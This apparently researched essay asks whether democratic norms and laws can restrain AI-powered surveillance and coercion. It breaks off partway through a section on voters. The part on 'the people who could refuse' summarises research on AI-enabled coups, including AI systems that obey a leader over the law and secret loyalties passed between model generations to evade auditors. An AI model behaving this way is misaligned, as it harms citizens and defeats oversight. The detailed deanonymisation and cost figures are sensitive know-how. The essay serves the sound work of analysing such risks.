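# Can stable democracies rely on institutional norms to restrain powerful AI surveillance and control systems?

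## What does it mean to rely on norms to restrain AI surveillance?

An *AI surveillance system* is the data, sensors, models and computing that let a government identify, follow and analyse people at scale. Early versions already exist in democracies. In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2025) describes networks of thousands of street cameras in cities such as Chicago and New York, with software that lets police search the footage for a car or an item of clothing. A *control capability* is AI that a government uses to act on people, through automated enforcement, cyber operations or autonomous police and military systems. A speed camera that issues fines automatically is a small, everyday example. In *Essays in the Category "Privacy and Surveillance"*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier expects similar systems to issue immediate fines for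 shoplifting, littering and jaywalking.

Democratic governments want these tools to stop terrorist attacks and keep up with hostile states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has also argued that some future technologies may be so destructive that only preventive surveillance could contain them. The worry is that a government will turn the tools on its critics. The usual reply is that institutions would prevent this in a stable democracy, meaning one with a long record of free elections and peaceful changes of government.

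President Barack Obama gave that reply on 7 June 2013, the week newspapers began publishing leaked documents about the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States. The Washington Times (2013) reported that he pointed to oversight by Congress and federal judges, and said of the staff that "they operate like professionals." If people could not trust the executive, Congress or the judges, he added, "then we're going to have some problems here."

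### The argument in four premises

Written out, the reasoning is:

1. The government builds the system for a legitimate purpose.
2. Law and custom forbid misuse of the system.
3. Officials will obey those rules, or someone will stop them if they do not.
4. The rules, and the obedience or enforcement behind them, will last for as long as the system exists.

Therefore the country can safely build it.

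*Misuse* here refers only to using a system to punish lawful dissent, weaken political rivals or escape removal from office, whether or not a law permits it. A police force that goes through parking records to list everyone who attended an opposition rally is misusing them. The definition includes legal uses because a government can often punish a rival under valid statutes. In his September 2025 essay *Digital Threat Modeling Under Authoritarianism*, Schneier gives the example of the Trump administration pursuing perceived enemies for mortgage fraud. Mortgage fraud is a real crime, but Schneier objects to how the administration picked its targets.

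Anyone with enough access can check the first three premises today by reading the statute, watching the inspectors at work and looking at who is in charge. The fourth is a forecast, and it covers future officials because surveillance systems last a long time. President Truman set up the NSA in 1952, and fourteen presidents have been able to use it.

The forecast that norms will hold is demanding because a risk that looks negligible to the government that builds a system can be about even over the system's life. Suppose that in any one year there is a 1 percent chance that a government wants to misuse the system and nobody stops it. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one such year in *n* years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 4 percent over a four-year presidential term and 52 percent over 74 years, the age of the NSA in 2026. The 1 percent is invented, and real years are not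 independent, since a country with strong courts this year will probably have them next year too. This clustering makes a period of misuse less likely than the formula implies, but longer if it happens.

A defender of the argument has two decent answers. The first is that institutions are meant to outlast individuals, so a rule that bound the first president may well bind the tenth. This is a factual claim that the history of democracies can support or undermine. The second is that a later government could switch the system off if politics became dangerous. That answer requires nearly as much faith in future officials as the premise it replaces, because somebody has to see the danger in time and have the power to act on it, and the people best placed to do so are the ones in office, who may be the danger.

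The legitimate purpose can also be lost gradually. *Repurposing* means using data or a tool for a purpose other than the original one, as when a school introduces door cards for fire safety and later uses them to check which teachers arrive late. Repurposing is not always misuse, but approval for one purpose is little evidence that the next is legitimate. Cindy Cohn and Schneier (2026) argue in *25 Years of Mass Surveillance is Enough* that the mass surveillance the United States adopted against terrorism after September 2001 has grown far beyond that justification and is now a routine tool of law enforcement, including immigration enforcement.

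### Norms, legal limits and technical safeguards

People who speak of a democracy's "safeguards" usually have several different things in mind, and these fail in different ways.

An *institutional norm* is an unwritten rule of official conduct. For example, a defeated prime minister concedes on election night, though no statute requires it. Officials follow a norm because they expect others to follow it and expect colleagues, the press and voters to object when someone breaks it. If officials stop expecting objections, the norm disappears without any legislature repealing it.

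A *legal limit* is a written restriction on what an official may do, found in a constitution, a statute or a court order. For example, the police need a warrant to search a house. Legal limits have an advantage over norms because courts can enforce them. But enforcement requires somebody to bring a case and the government to obey the judge, and that obedience depends partly on norms.

Technology can also change what a law permits even if the law itself stays the same. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei responds to the objection that the US Constitution already forbids domestic mass surveillance. Amodei runs Anthropic, an AI company that supplies US intelligence and defence agencies, so he is not hostile to government use of AI. He thinks it would probably be constitutional for the government to record every conversation held in public. Nobody could have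 sorted through that many recordings before, but AI could transcribe them all and estimate the loyalties of most citizens.

Some legal limits on surveillance are part of laws that permit it. *Section 702*, part of US surveillance law, allows the government to collect foreigners' communications without a warrant, including those with Americans. If the government is targeting a businessman in Istanbul, it can collect an email sent to him by a supplier in Ohio, but it may not target the supplier under that section.

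An *oversight body* is a court, committee, inspector or board whose job is to check how officials use a power. A town's police complaints board is one example. *Capture* occurs when such a body, or anyone who holds a key to the system, comes under the control of the people they are supposed to check. A mayor who fills the complaints board with the police chief's friends has captured it without changing the town's rules.

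A *technical safeguard* is a limit built into a system's design, so that breaking it takes more than an order. Some bank deposit boxes open only with both the bank's key and the customer's, so a manager can't get one opened just by telling a clerk to do it. Schneier's digital example is the optional encryption on Apple's iCloud storage, which prevents even Apple from reading the data. He calls it a restriction "enforced by mathematics" and not by policy. In early 2025 the British government demanded that Apple weaken the protection, and Apple took steps to comply for its users in Britain. The encryption itself still worked, but the government could put pressure on the company that decides whether to offer it.

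### The warnings of 1975 and 2013

People worried about the fourth premise long before modern AI. In 1975 Senator Frank Church of Idaho led a Senate inquiry into the US intelligence agencies, which found that the NSA had kept a watch list with Americans on it. On 17 August he said on NBC's *Meet the Press* (1975) that the government's capacity to intercept messages "at any time could be turned around on the American people." If a dictator ever took charge, "there would be no way to fight back", because the government could learn of any attempt to organise resistance, however private. Church is often quoted as naming the NSA in these remarks, but he did not name it on air, and Salon's *Surveillance State evils* (2012) correctly puts the name in square brackets.

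Church named the agency ten weeks later, at its first public Senate hearing. In the official transcript, the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976), he observes that no statute established the NSA or defined what it could do. Executive directives were its only charter. A directive falls between a norm and a legal limit because it is written down, but the executive can rewrite it alone. Senator Richard Schweiker asked the NSA's director, General Lew Allen, whether someone with bad intentions could use the equipment to monitor conversations inside the United States. Allen supposed that it was "technically possible", though clearly against the directives, so there was no technical safeguard either.

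Senator Walter Mondale then asked whether the NSA's practice of intercepting only communications with a foreign end was "a matter of policy and not of law", and Allen agreed that no law drew the line precisely there. Mondale asked what would happen on "another day and another President" if someone pressed the head of the agency to find out whether domestic dissent was really foreign. Allen said he could not project into an unknown future, but promised that there was no possibility of it "under any combination of the present players". Mondale accepted the promise but said the committee had to think about a future "President 'A'". He wanted a restraint that would still work after the officials of 1975 had gone, so he asked for a statute, and Allen did not object.

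In 1978, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which brought the NSA's surveillance before a special secret court, according to the National Constitution Center's *Looking back at the Church Committee* (2019).

The phrase "turnkey tyranny" comes from Edward Snowden, the NSA contractor behind the 2013 leaks. *The Guardian* revealed his identity on 9 June 2013 in an article by Greenwald, MacAskill and Poitras (2013), *Edward Snowden*. The phrase comes at the end of the accompanying video interview, not in the article; readers transcribed the interview in Rap Genius' *Interview On NSA Whistleblowing (Full Transcript)*. Snowden says there that only "policy" restricts the surveillance state, and that some day a newly elected leader will cite a crisis and "flip the switch". A turnkey building is ready for the buyer to move into, and Snowden's point was that a future tyrant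 would have nothing left to build. A year earlier, the digital-rights group EFF (2012) had quoted a former NSA official who held his thumb and forefinger close together and said that the country was "that far from a turnkey totalitarian state."

Snowden's claim about policy was truer of 1975 than of 2013, because by 2013 a statute and a court restricted surveillance, though they had not always been enough. In 2005 *The New York Times* revealed that the government had bypassed the court to monitor Americans after the attacks of September 2001. Snowden told Greenwald and colleagues that he had put off leaking when Obama won in 2008 because he expected the new president to rein in surveillance policies, but then watched him extend them.

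Both warnings are predictions, and in the half-century since Church spoke, no American president has imposed the total tyranny he described. That record offers only a little reassurance, because the danger was always supposed to be rare and because large-scale surveillance needed many people during that period. Amodei accepts that democracies normally have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own citizens. But he worries that a government could get around those safeguards, and the norms that support them, because AI tools need so few operators. He still wants democracies to have the tools, within limits.

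### Abuse, correction and the loss of correction

The senators of 1975 were partly addressing different questions. John Tower, the committee's vice chairman, opposed the public hearing and pointed out that an exhaustive investigation had found "only two major abuses in 23 years", both of which had ended. This was a fair point about how often abuses had occurred and whether they had been corrected, but it didn't answer Mondale, who was asking about a president who might not let anyone correct them. These are three separate questions, and evidence that settles one may be almost no help in answering another.

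*Will there be some abuse?* Abuse is broader than misuse and covers any improper use, including a clerk looking up a former partner. Audits, access logs and court rulings can provide direct evidence, and one documented case is enough to answer yes. The answer is very likely yes for any large system that thousands of people use over decades. Supporters of surveillance can concede this without weakening their case much, because police forces and hospitals also have abuses and few people propose closing them all.

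*Will anyone find the abuse and correct it?* The useful evidence here is how long an abuse lasted, who uncovered it and whether it then stopped. The American record is mixed. Britt Snider, who investigated the NSA for the Church Committee, wrote in 1999 that the inquiry had led the agency to set up a system that kept it within the law (quoted by the National Constitution Center). Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, was less reassured in an interview with Welna (2015), in *Latest Domestic Surveillance Issues Conjure Up Church Committee's Probe*. She said that it had taken the most rigorous congressional investigation in history to dig up the evidence, and that without another one nobody could be sure abuse was not going on. As her argument implies, any count of known cases leaves out undiscovered abuses. Official oversight bodies did much of the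 correcting, but they did not raise the alarm in either 1975 or 2013. A newspaper exposé prompted the 1975 inquiry, and a contractor started the 2013 debate.

*Could abuse of the system end the ability to correct it?* Suppose a government uses its surveillance system to identify reporters' sources, then to find something embarrassing about the judges, then to arrest the organisers of a protest before it begins. Each step also removes a way the country might have discovered or reversed the others. Church had this danger in mind when he spoke on television of "the abyss from which there is no return."

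Past surveillance scandals are poor evidence on this question, however many there are, because every scandal the public knows about happened where exposure still worked, at least eventually. Better evidence comes from countries that have gone through *democratic backsliding*, a gradual loss of democratic quality usually led by an elected government. In a typical case, a ruling party takes over the public broadcaster one year and packs the courts the next, while elections continue on schedule. The relevant measure is how often such countries achieve *recovery*, a return to their earlier level of democracy, as when voters remove that party from office, and the broadcaster and courts regain their independence. But most of this evidence comes from governments that did not have powerful AI.

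Whether a country should accept the invented 52 percent risk depends on what happens in a bad year. If a bad year means a scandal, an inquiry and a new statute, a country might reasonably accept one in a lifetime in exchange for a useful system. It could not accept the same odds if its institutions could not undo the damage.

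## What does AI change about a government's power to watch and coerce?

Older surveillance states needed people to do the watching and a great many people to carry out orders. These practical limits did not depend on laws or courts, and they protected people in democracies as well as dictatorships. AI has already greatly reduced the labor needed for watching. It is less certain whether AI will also let leaders manage without obedient people, but that question matters more because a government that knows everything about its opponents still needs someone to arrest them.

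### The labour of watching

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, tried to watch a whole society using human labor. According to the BStU, the official archive of its files, the ministry had 91,015 full-time employees by 1988 and another 189,000 unofficial collaborators, who informed on people around them under false names. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) puts the country's population at 16 million, which makes one employee or informer for every 57 people. A country of 300 million would need 1.7 million employees and 3.5 million informers to match that ratio.

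Democracies had a version of the same problem. James Ball, who worked on *The Guardian*'s reporting of the Snowden leaks, recalls in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026) that the NSA collected far more than it could analyse. When Congress asked what the billions of dollars had achieved, the agency could point only to detecting an $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. London is full of cameras, but almost nobody watches the footage.

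Some rough arithmetic shows how much AI changes this. AI companies charge by the *token*, a piece of text about three-quarters as long as an English word. Suppose that each of 300 million people produces 10,000 tokens of text a day in messages, emails and transcribed calls. A human reader would need about half an hour to get through one person's day, so the government would need nearly 19 million full-time readers. For a language model the job comes to

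300 million × 10,000 × 365 ≈ 1.1 quadrillion tokens a year.

At a round price of $0.10 per million tokens, that costs about $110 million a year. Actual prices in late 2026 are a little higher. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) reports that this Chinese model costs $0.15 per million tokens of new text outside peak hours, or $164 million a year. Having the model write a 100-token note on every person every day would add about $7 million. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite* lists the cheaper of the two models at $0.30 per million tokens, or about $330 million a year.

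A more capable model costs much more. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at $4 per million tokens, double the promotional price that ended on 30 November 2026. Using it to read all the text would cost $4.4 billion a year. But a government could have a cheap model read everything and pass the most interesting 1 percent to the expensive one, for an extra $44 million a year.

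For comparison, $164 million would pay about 1,600 officials at $100,000 each. That sum covers only the reading. The government must still obtain the text by getting a court order, pressuring phone companies or buying commercial data, then store it and decrypt whatever is encrypted. But the price of reading is no longer much of an obstacle, and the supplier need not be one either, because anyone can download DeepSeek's model and run it on their own computers, where the company can't see what they do with it.

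### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Reading everything helps a government only if the software can work out what the text reveals. On one important task, identifying anonymous authors, there is now good evidence from Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

The researchers needed anonymous accounts whose owners they already knew. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, and had a model strip out names, links and usernames. They then gave an AI agent a summary of each person's posts and let it search the web. The agent correctly named 226 people, or 67 percent. It declined to guess in many of the other cases, so 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

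In a larger test, the researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the same people. A model summarised every account, and a similarity search produced the 100 most likely candidates for each profile. A cheap model then picked one candidate, and a stronger model checked the choice. When set strictly enough that 99 percent of its answers were right, the system found 45.1 percent of the matches. An older statistical method, which they adapted from an attack on anonymised Netflix ratings, found 0.1 percent.

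Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their own LinkedIn pages are easier to find than people who are trying to hide. Rates were lower on harder material. Anthropic had published interviews with scientists after removing some identifying details, and the agent named 9 of the 33 scientists it was tried on, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand. When the researchers matched Reddit users only by the films they discussed, the strict setting found 2.8 percent. People who had written more were much easier to match. At a looser setting, where 90 percent of answers were right, the system found 3.1 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

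A skilled investigator could have spotted the same clues, so AI mainly changes the cost. Suppose a minister wants the names behind 100,000 hostile accounts. At $1 to $4 per account, the search would cost at most $400,000, and even a 10 percent success rate would produce 10,000 names. Human investigators would have needed a few hours for each account, and no police force could have spared that much time to pursue a minister's grudge.

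Software might also replace some informers. Ball imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI personas that build a history of posts over several months, then join the private chat groups where people organise protests. He argues that existing models could do this. Lermen and colleagues cite an experiment that supports part of his claim, in which AI agents researched people online and wrote them deceptive emails. Recipients clicked the links about as often as they did when human experts wrote the emails. But getting a click is much easier than keeping the trust of wary activists for months.

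### The people who could refuse

The Stasi's files did not stop citizens from occupying its offices, starting in December 1989, or from storming its Berlin headquarters in January 1990. The ministry had 91,000 employees and could presumably have resisted if enough people had been willing to give the order and enough others to obey it.

A crime that needs many helpers is hard to carry out and harder to hide. Suppose a plan to spy on the opposition needs 500 people, each with only a 1 percent chance of refusing or telling a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that all 500 go along quietly is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent. If AI replaces all but ten of them, the chance rises to about 90 percent. Real officials do not decide independently, because leaders choose loyal people and fear spreads through an office. Large numbers therefore protect less than the formula implies, though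 ten reliable accomplices are still much easier to find than 500.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, explains how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power without needing other people's cooperation, even in an established democracy. The simplest way is to replace staff with AI systems that put one leader's orders above the law. These systems would not refuse to fire on a crowd, as a soldier might, or call a reporter when ordered to lose an opposition party's registration papers, as a civil servant might.

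Military AI systems could end up obeying a head of state's illegal orders without anyone announcing that as the aim. The head of state is often also the commander-in-chief, and so has a legitimate reason to want military systems to obey. The designers may never decide what a system should do when an order conflicts with the law, especially if the government rushes it into service during a war. Developers could instead train the systems to refuse illegal orders, but somebody would have to insist on that against the leader's wishes.

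An AI system's loyalty can also be secret. Forethought describes a hypothetical chief executive who has replaced engineers with obedient AI and tells that AI to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems. That generation passes the loyalty on, and eventually an army buys the product. The generals think they command their weapons, so they don't know there is any reason to refuse them, and the engineers who might have noticed the loyalty no longer work at the company. In April 2025 Forethought judged that such deception was still basic and easy to discover. It expected detection methods to improve too, but worried that outside auditors would have weaker AI and less access than the company they were auditing.

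Or a few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves. A president who wants to get around a hostile court needs lawyers, strategists and perhaps hackers, any of whom might leak. With sole use of an AI that outperforms all of them, the president wouldn't have to tell anyone, and the court would have weaker tools to defend itself. Forethought expects access to narrow because there are good reasons to restrict dangerous capabilities, and because the executives who impose the restrictions can exempt themselves. Each of the three routes can also make the others easier. For example, a leader with exclusive access could ask the AI how to get loyal systems into the army.

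Forethought says that all this requires AI far beyond that of 2025, and a coup without soldiers also requires robots that can replace them. Office work is much easier to automate. Governments often hold legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully, and Forethought points out that cheap AI labour would let them use those powers selectively. A tax authority could examine every donor to an opposition party and leave the ruling party's donors alone, with no clerk who might notice the pattern and leak it, as Edward Snowden, a contractor with a desk job, leaked evidence of NSA surveillance.

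Human refusal has never been fully dependable. The Stasi found plenty of staff, and Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some of which needed only a few battalions. But soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt a coup, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. This institutional norm works only while people do the jobs, so it can stop working when a government automates them, even if nobody breaks it.

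Hadshar has since put more weight on a slower process that might not involve a coup. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in December 2025, she argued that elections could continue while mattering less and less. Today, governments need workers' taxes, and workers can strike. If AI did nearly all valuable work, governments could fund themselves with revenue from AI companies, much as some oil states do with oil, and strikes would no longer be a threat. People might also depend on AI to make sense of a fast-changing world, so whoever controlled those systems could influence what the public noticed. In her example, voters choose between candidates who offer bigger state handouts while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy.

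Hadshar accepts that the strongest objection to her view is that nearly everyone would lose from such a concentration of power, including many people who are powerful now, so they would band together to stop it. She replies that the change might come too fast, that wars and unemployment could distract people, and that rising investment returns could buy off much of the elite. None of this has happened yet, and Hadshar says she would not worry about *extreme* concentration if AI stayed at its current level, so her account is best read as a forecast about much more complete automation. It suggests that a country watching only for a coup could miss the loss of its other protections.

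### Thresholds and false alarms

Some political scientists think fears of an all-seeing AI state are exaggerated. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, accept that AI helps governments track known individuals, but doubt it can pick out unknown opponents from a whole population. A system that tries to do so gives each person a risk score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the police act. If the threshold is low, the police harass many innocent people, who may turn against the government, but if it is high, the police miss real threats.

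The difficulty is greatest when real targets are rare. Suppose that 3,000 people in a country of 300 million are planning violence. The system detects 99 percent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else:

- Real targets flagged: 0.99 × 3,000 = 2,970
- Innocent people flagged: 0.001 × 299,997,000 ≈ 300,000

The police get a list of about 303,000 names, of which 1 percent are right.

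Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic", because better analysis could reduce the false alarms, even though it can't make plotters more common. If the false-alarm rate fell a hundredfold, to 0.001 percent, the list would shrink to about 6,000 names, half of them actual plotters. AI could also do some of the checking. At the $1 to $4 per profile that Lermen and colleagues paid, a second look at all 303,000 people would cost about $1 million at most. But a second model reading the same text may well repeat the first one's mistakes.

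Lermen and colleagues offer some evidence that LLMs can identify rare targets. In a test on Reddit accounts, they estimated that their system could find at least 9 percent of matches, with 90 percent of its answers right, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. That estimate is fragile because it requires the system to wrongly name only about one in a million of the people without a match, and the experiment included just 5,000 of them. Making no mistakes among 5,000 people is weak evidence about the error rate among millions. Linking two accounts is also easier than predicting a crime, because the answer already exists when the system starts looking.

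Anastasopoulos and Lian have better reasons to doubt that improved AI will solve the problem. People who know that software is monitoring them invent code words, leave their phones at home or meet in person, so past data becomes a poor guide to their behaviour. Officials also distort the data. A local police chief may hide incidents to please superiors who want calm, or exaggerate them for superiors who want vigilance.

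False alarms are ruinous for lawful policing, which has to justify what it does to each person. No honest judge would grant a warrant on a 1 percent chance that the suspect is guilty, and wrongly searching 300,000 homes would be a national scandal. But a government that wants to frighten people doesn't need that accuracy. If it sends a warning to all 303,000 people and most of them stop going to protests, the false alarms have helped it. People who never received a warning may stay home too, because they can't tell what would put them on the list. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where inmates never know whether a guard is watching.

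Much misuse also doesn't involve searching for unknown people. A government that wants to weaken a rival already knows the rival's name. During a banking scandal in China's Henan province in 2022, depositors planned to travel to a protest, and local officials reportedly stopped them by turning the health codes on their phones red, as if they were a covid risk. The officials needed only a list of depositors. The threshold objection is therefore a strong argument against the usual justification for mass surveillance, which is finding hidden terrorists, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the danger of misuse.

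Anastasopoulos and Lian would reply that intimidation also carries risks for the government. People who pretend to be loyal still hold grievances, and rulers who mistake silence for support may be caught by surprise. China's covid controls provoked protests in several cities in November 2022, and the government abandoned the strictest of them within weeks, though it also detained some protesters. Iran put up AI cameras to catch women without headscarves and still faced enormous protests in January 2026. The government survived those protests by using live ammunition and foreign militias, so it still needed people who were willing to shoot. The risks should be greater for a government in a working democracy, because 300,000 wrongly flagged people can vote, sue and talk to reporters.

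### Facial recognition and protest in China

Examples of protests that happened anyway don't show how many the technology prevented. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tried to measure this in *AI-tocracy* (2023), using records of Chinese government contracts for facial recognition and data on local unrest. They found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest.

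Protests often die down by themselves, so a before-and-after comparison could mislead. The economists therefore also used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is unrelated to police budgets. Weather that favoured protest led to less of it in places that had already bought more facial recognition. They also found that companies with these government contracts later developed more new software, for commercial customers as well as for the state, so repression and innovation supported each other.

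This is evidence that the technology can suppress protest on average, which is compatible with the large protests of 2022. But the study measured the combined effect of the cameras and the Chinese police, who can detain a protester they identify with little to fear from judges, newspapers or voters. It therefore doesn't show what would happen if a stable democracy bought the same equipment. It is a better guide to what a government could do with equipment it already owned if the courts and the press had stopped restraining it.

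Surveillance technology may not differ much between democracies and autocracies. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems, including Flock's number-plate cameras in the United States, the British police's facial-recognition vans and China's predictive policing platform. The researchers found features that make a system useful for repression under both types of government, though they had expected these features to vary greatly between them. The features included the use of administrative data for policing and human reviewers who fail to provide a real check on the software. Six cases can't establish how common these features are, and the researchers did not measure whether any of the systems reduced protest. But the comparison gives little reason to expect that cameras would be harder to misuse just because a democracy bought them.

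## How do norms and legal limits restrain a government, and how do they fail?

If democracies and dictatorships buy much the same cameras, a democracy's protection has to come from the rules on their use. But rulers control the police and the army, so it isn't obvious why they would obey those rules. In an influential paper, *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law*, the political scientist Barry Weingast (1997) argued that rulers respect a limit when they expect enough citizens to act together against them if they cross it.

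### Why a ruler obeys

Weingast's model has a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B, who might be two parties, regions or religions. Suppose the ruler seizes land from group B, which costs B 3. Either group can resist at a cost of 1, but resistance works only if both groups join. The possible losses are:

| | A resists | A stays out |
|---|---|---|
| B resists | A loses 1, B loses 1 | A loses 0, B loses 4 |
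| B gives in | A loses 1, B loses 3 | A loses 0, B loses 3 |

A loses less by staying out, whatever B does. B knows this, so it accepts a loss of 3 rather than lose 4 in a failed revolt. The ruler therefore keeps the land, although A and B could have stopped the seizure together and lost a total of 2.

When the ruler attacks both groups at once, each loses 1 if both resist, 3 if neither does and 4 if it resists alone. Each group now wants to resist only if it expects the other to, so the same people can be free or oppressed depending on what they expect of each other.

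Group A does have a reason to help B if the same ruler might target A next. Suppose that helping today deters all later violations, while refusing ends the alliance and leaves a probability *q* that A will be the next victim, with nobody to help it. A loses 1 by helping and an average of 3*q* by refusing, so it should help if *q* is more than one third. Weingast's historical example is England in the 1680s. The Crown pushed its Whig opponents out of local government with Tory help, and then James II turned on the Tories too. The two parties joined forces to replace him in 1688, and Parliament wrote down what kings could no longer do, so both parties knew in advance which acts they should resist together.

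### When nobody can see the violation

The landowners in this example know when the ruler has taken their land, but people under surveillance often don't know that anyone is watching. Suppose B thinks there is a probability *p* that a violation has occurred, and is sure that A will help. If B resists, B loses 1 whether or not the suspicion is right. If B gives in, B loses 3 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong, or 3*p* on average. B therefore resists only if 3*p* > 1, or *p* > 1/3. Citizens who think there is a 30 percent chance that the government is reading the opposition's messages will not resist, even if it is reading all of them.

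If B also doubts that A will help, and puts the probability of A's help at *r*, the condition becomes 3*pr* > 1. A probability of 0.5 for each is not enough, because 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.75. These numbers are invented, and someone who cares about the principle will resist at lower odds, but anyone who stands to lose something by resisting has a threshold of this kind.

Secrecy keeps *p* low. If the police search 10,000 houses, the households know about it, but an agency can use a language model to read 10,000 people's messages without anyone outside the agency knowing. Technical complexity can keep *p* low even after a programme becomes public, because people disagree about whether it crossed the line. Under Section 702, for example, American analysts can search already collected messages for an American's name. According to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising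 independence questions* (2026), they must believe that the search is reasonably likely to return useful information. It is much easier to tell whether an officer had a warrant than whether an analyst's belief was reasonable.

Precise surveillance also weakens other groups' reason to help. Soldiers who search every house on a street to find one activist give the neighbours a grievance of their own. If software finds the activist without disturbing anyone else, the neighbours may reasonably think they will never be targets, so *q* stays low and they stay out.

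The model also shows why a leak can matter so much. In 2013 Snowden's documents raised *p* for everyone at once, and because newspapers printed them, each reader knew that others had seen them, which raised *r*. An oversight body with access to secret files can raise both routinely, without a leak. By disabling that body, a government can make resistance less likely without confronting the public.

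Real resistance is more complicated than this. Countries have more than two groups, some protests succeed without everyone, and a judge or a general can sometimes stop a violation before citizens need to act. But judges and generals face a similar problem. A judge who rules against the government, for example, needs other officials to enforce the ruling.

### Mutual toleration and forbearance

In *How Democracies Die* (2018), the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt argue that two institutional norms supported American democracy for most of the twentieth century. *Mutual toleration* means accepting that political opponents are legitimate and may govern if they win. *Forbearance* means not using a legal power to its full extent when doing so would clearly violate the spirit of the law.

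Congress can change the size of the Supreme Court by an ordinary statute, so a party that controls Congress and the presidency could add as many friendly judges as it liked. Franklin Roosevelt tried to add up to six in 1937, soon after a landslide victory. The norm against packing the court held because members of his own party enforced it. Democrats held about three quarters of the Senate, which voted 70 to 20 to send the bill back to committee, where it died.

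The two norms depend on each other. A government can hold back when it sees the opposition as a normal rival, because losing the next election would be bearable. If it sees them as traitors, it has every reason to use all its power, and it may regard watching them as ordinary counter-espionage, which was the danger Senator Mondale had in mind in 1975.

Levitsky and Ziblatt acknowledge that Democrats and Republicans learned to tolerate each other partly because both had stopped contesting the exclusion of Black citizens from voting in the South. The norms protected people whom both parties regarded as full members of the political system. In the 1960s, when relations between the parties were still fairly good, the FBI tapped Martin Luther King's telephones. A country can therefore have strong norms between politicians and still give little protection to groups they exclude.

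### Weakening limits without openly breaking the law

The law professor Mark Tushnet (2004) coined the term *constitutional hardball* for moves that are legal but conflict with shared assumptions about how politics should work. The Republican Senate broke no law in its handling of two Supreme Court nominations. In 2016 it refused for nearly ten months to hold a hearing on Obama's nominee, arguing that voters should choose the next president first. In 2020 it confirmed Trump's nominee eight days before a presidential election.

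Hardball can spread because a party would be foolish to keep a rule that its opponents have abandoned. In 2025 Texas Republicans redrew the state's congressional districts mid-decade to win more seats, and Californians then voted for a new map that favoured Democrats.

A government can also weaken an oversight body just by leaving its seats empty. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews American counterterrorism programmes, has five seats, but by early 2017 only one was filled. According to The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017), the board's former chairman David Medine said that it could no longer conduct business until the president and Senate appointed more members.

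Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) uses the term *executive aggrandisement* for a longer process in which an elected leader weakens the checks on executive power one at a time, usually through legal channels such as a parliamentary vote or a referendum. Bermeo finds that coups have become less common and this kind of erosion more common. Weingast's model helps explain why it works. If each group loses 0.5 from one step and would lose 1 by resisting, no group will resist that step just to avoid its own loss. After six such steps, each group has lost 3, as much as from the seizure of land, even though resisting any single step was never worthwhile. Citizens could avoid this by looking ahead and resisting the first step, but then they have to convince others that a small change is the start of something worse. Step-by-step erosion can also happen quickly. V-Dem, a Swedish institute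 that measures democracy, considers the American case since January 2025 the fastest executive aggrandisement in modern history, according to Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026).

Some leaders expand their power mainly through the law itself. *Autocratic Legalism in Venezuela* (Javier Corrales, 2015) describes how Hugo Chávez's government passed laws that gave it new powers, applied existing laws selectively against critics, and ignored laws that stood in its way. *Autocratic Legalism* (Kim Lane Scheppele, 2018) extends the idea to other elected leaders who use their mandates to rewrite laws and constitutions until the leaders are hard to remove from office.

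Hungary's government used legal changes to remove the official in charge of privacy. Viktor Orbán's party won 53 percent of the vote in 2010 but more than two thirds of the seats, enough to write a new constitution alone. As part of the constitutional change, the government abolished the data protection commissioner's office and ended his six-year term early, on the last day of 2011. A new authority with a new head took over. The European Union's Court of Justice ruled in April 2014 that Hungary had violated the commissioner's independence, but by then his original term had only months left.

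Much of this was legal or arguably legal, so checking whether officials broke the law is not enough. Governments also have good reasons to reform courts and agencies, and a new majority that replaces officials is often doing what its voters asked for. The more telling sign is whether the changes make it harder for opponents to expose the government or to beat it in court or at an election.

### Do voters punish their own side?

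In a country with two main parties, group A is often the governing party's voters. The opposition will object to a violation anyway, so the outcome may depend on how many of the government's supporters object too.

Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik (2020) tested this in *Democracy in America?*. In 2018 they asked about 1,700 Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates. They randomly varied the candidates' parties, policies and backgrounds, and gave some an undemocratic position, such as ignoring court rulings by judges from the other party or prosecuting journalists who accused them of misconduct without naming sources.

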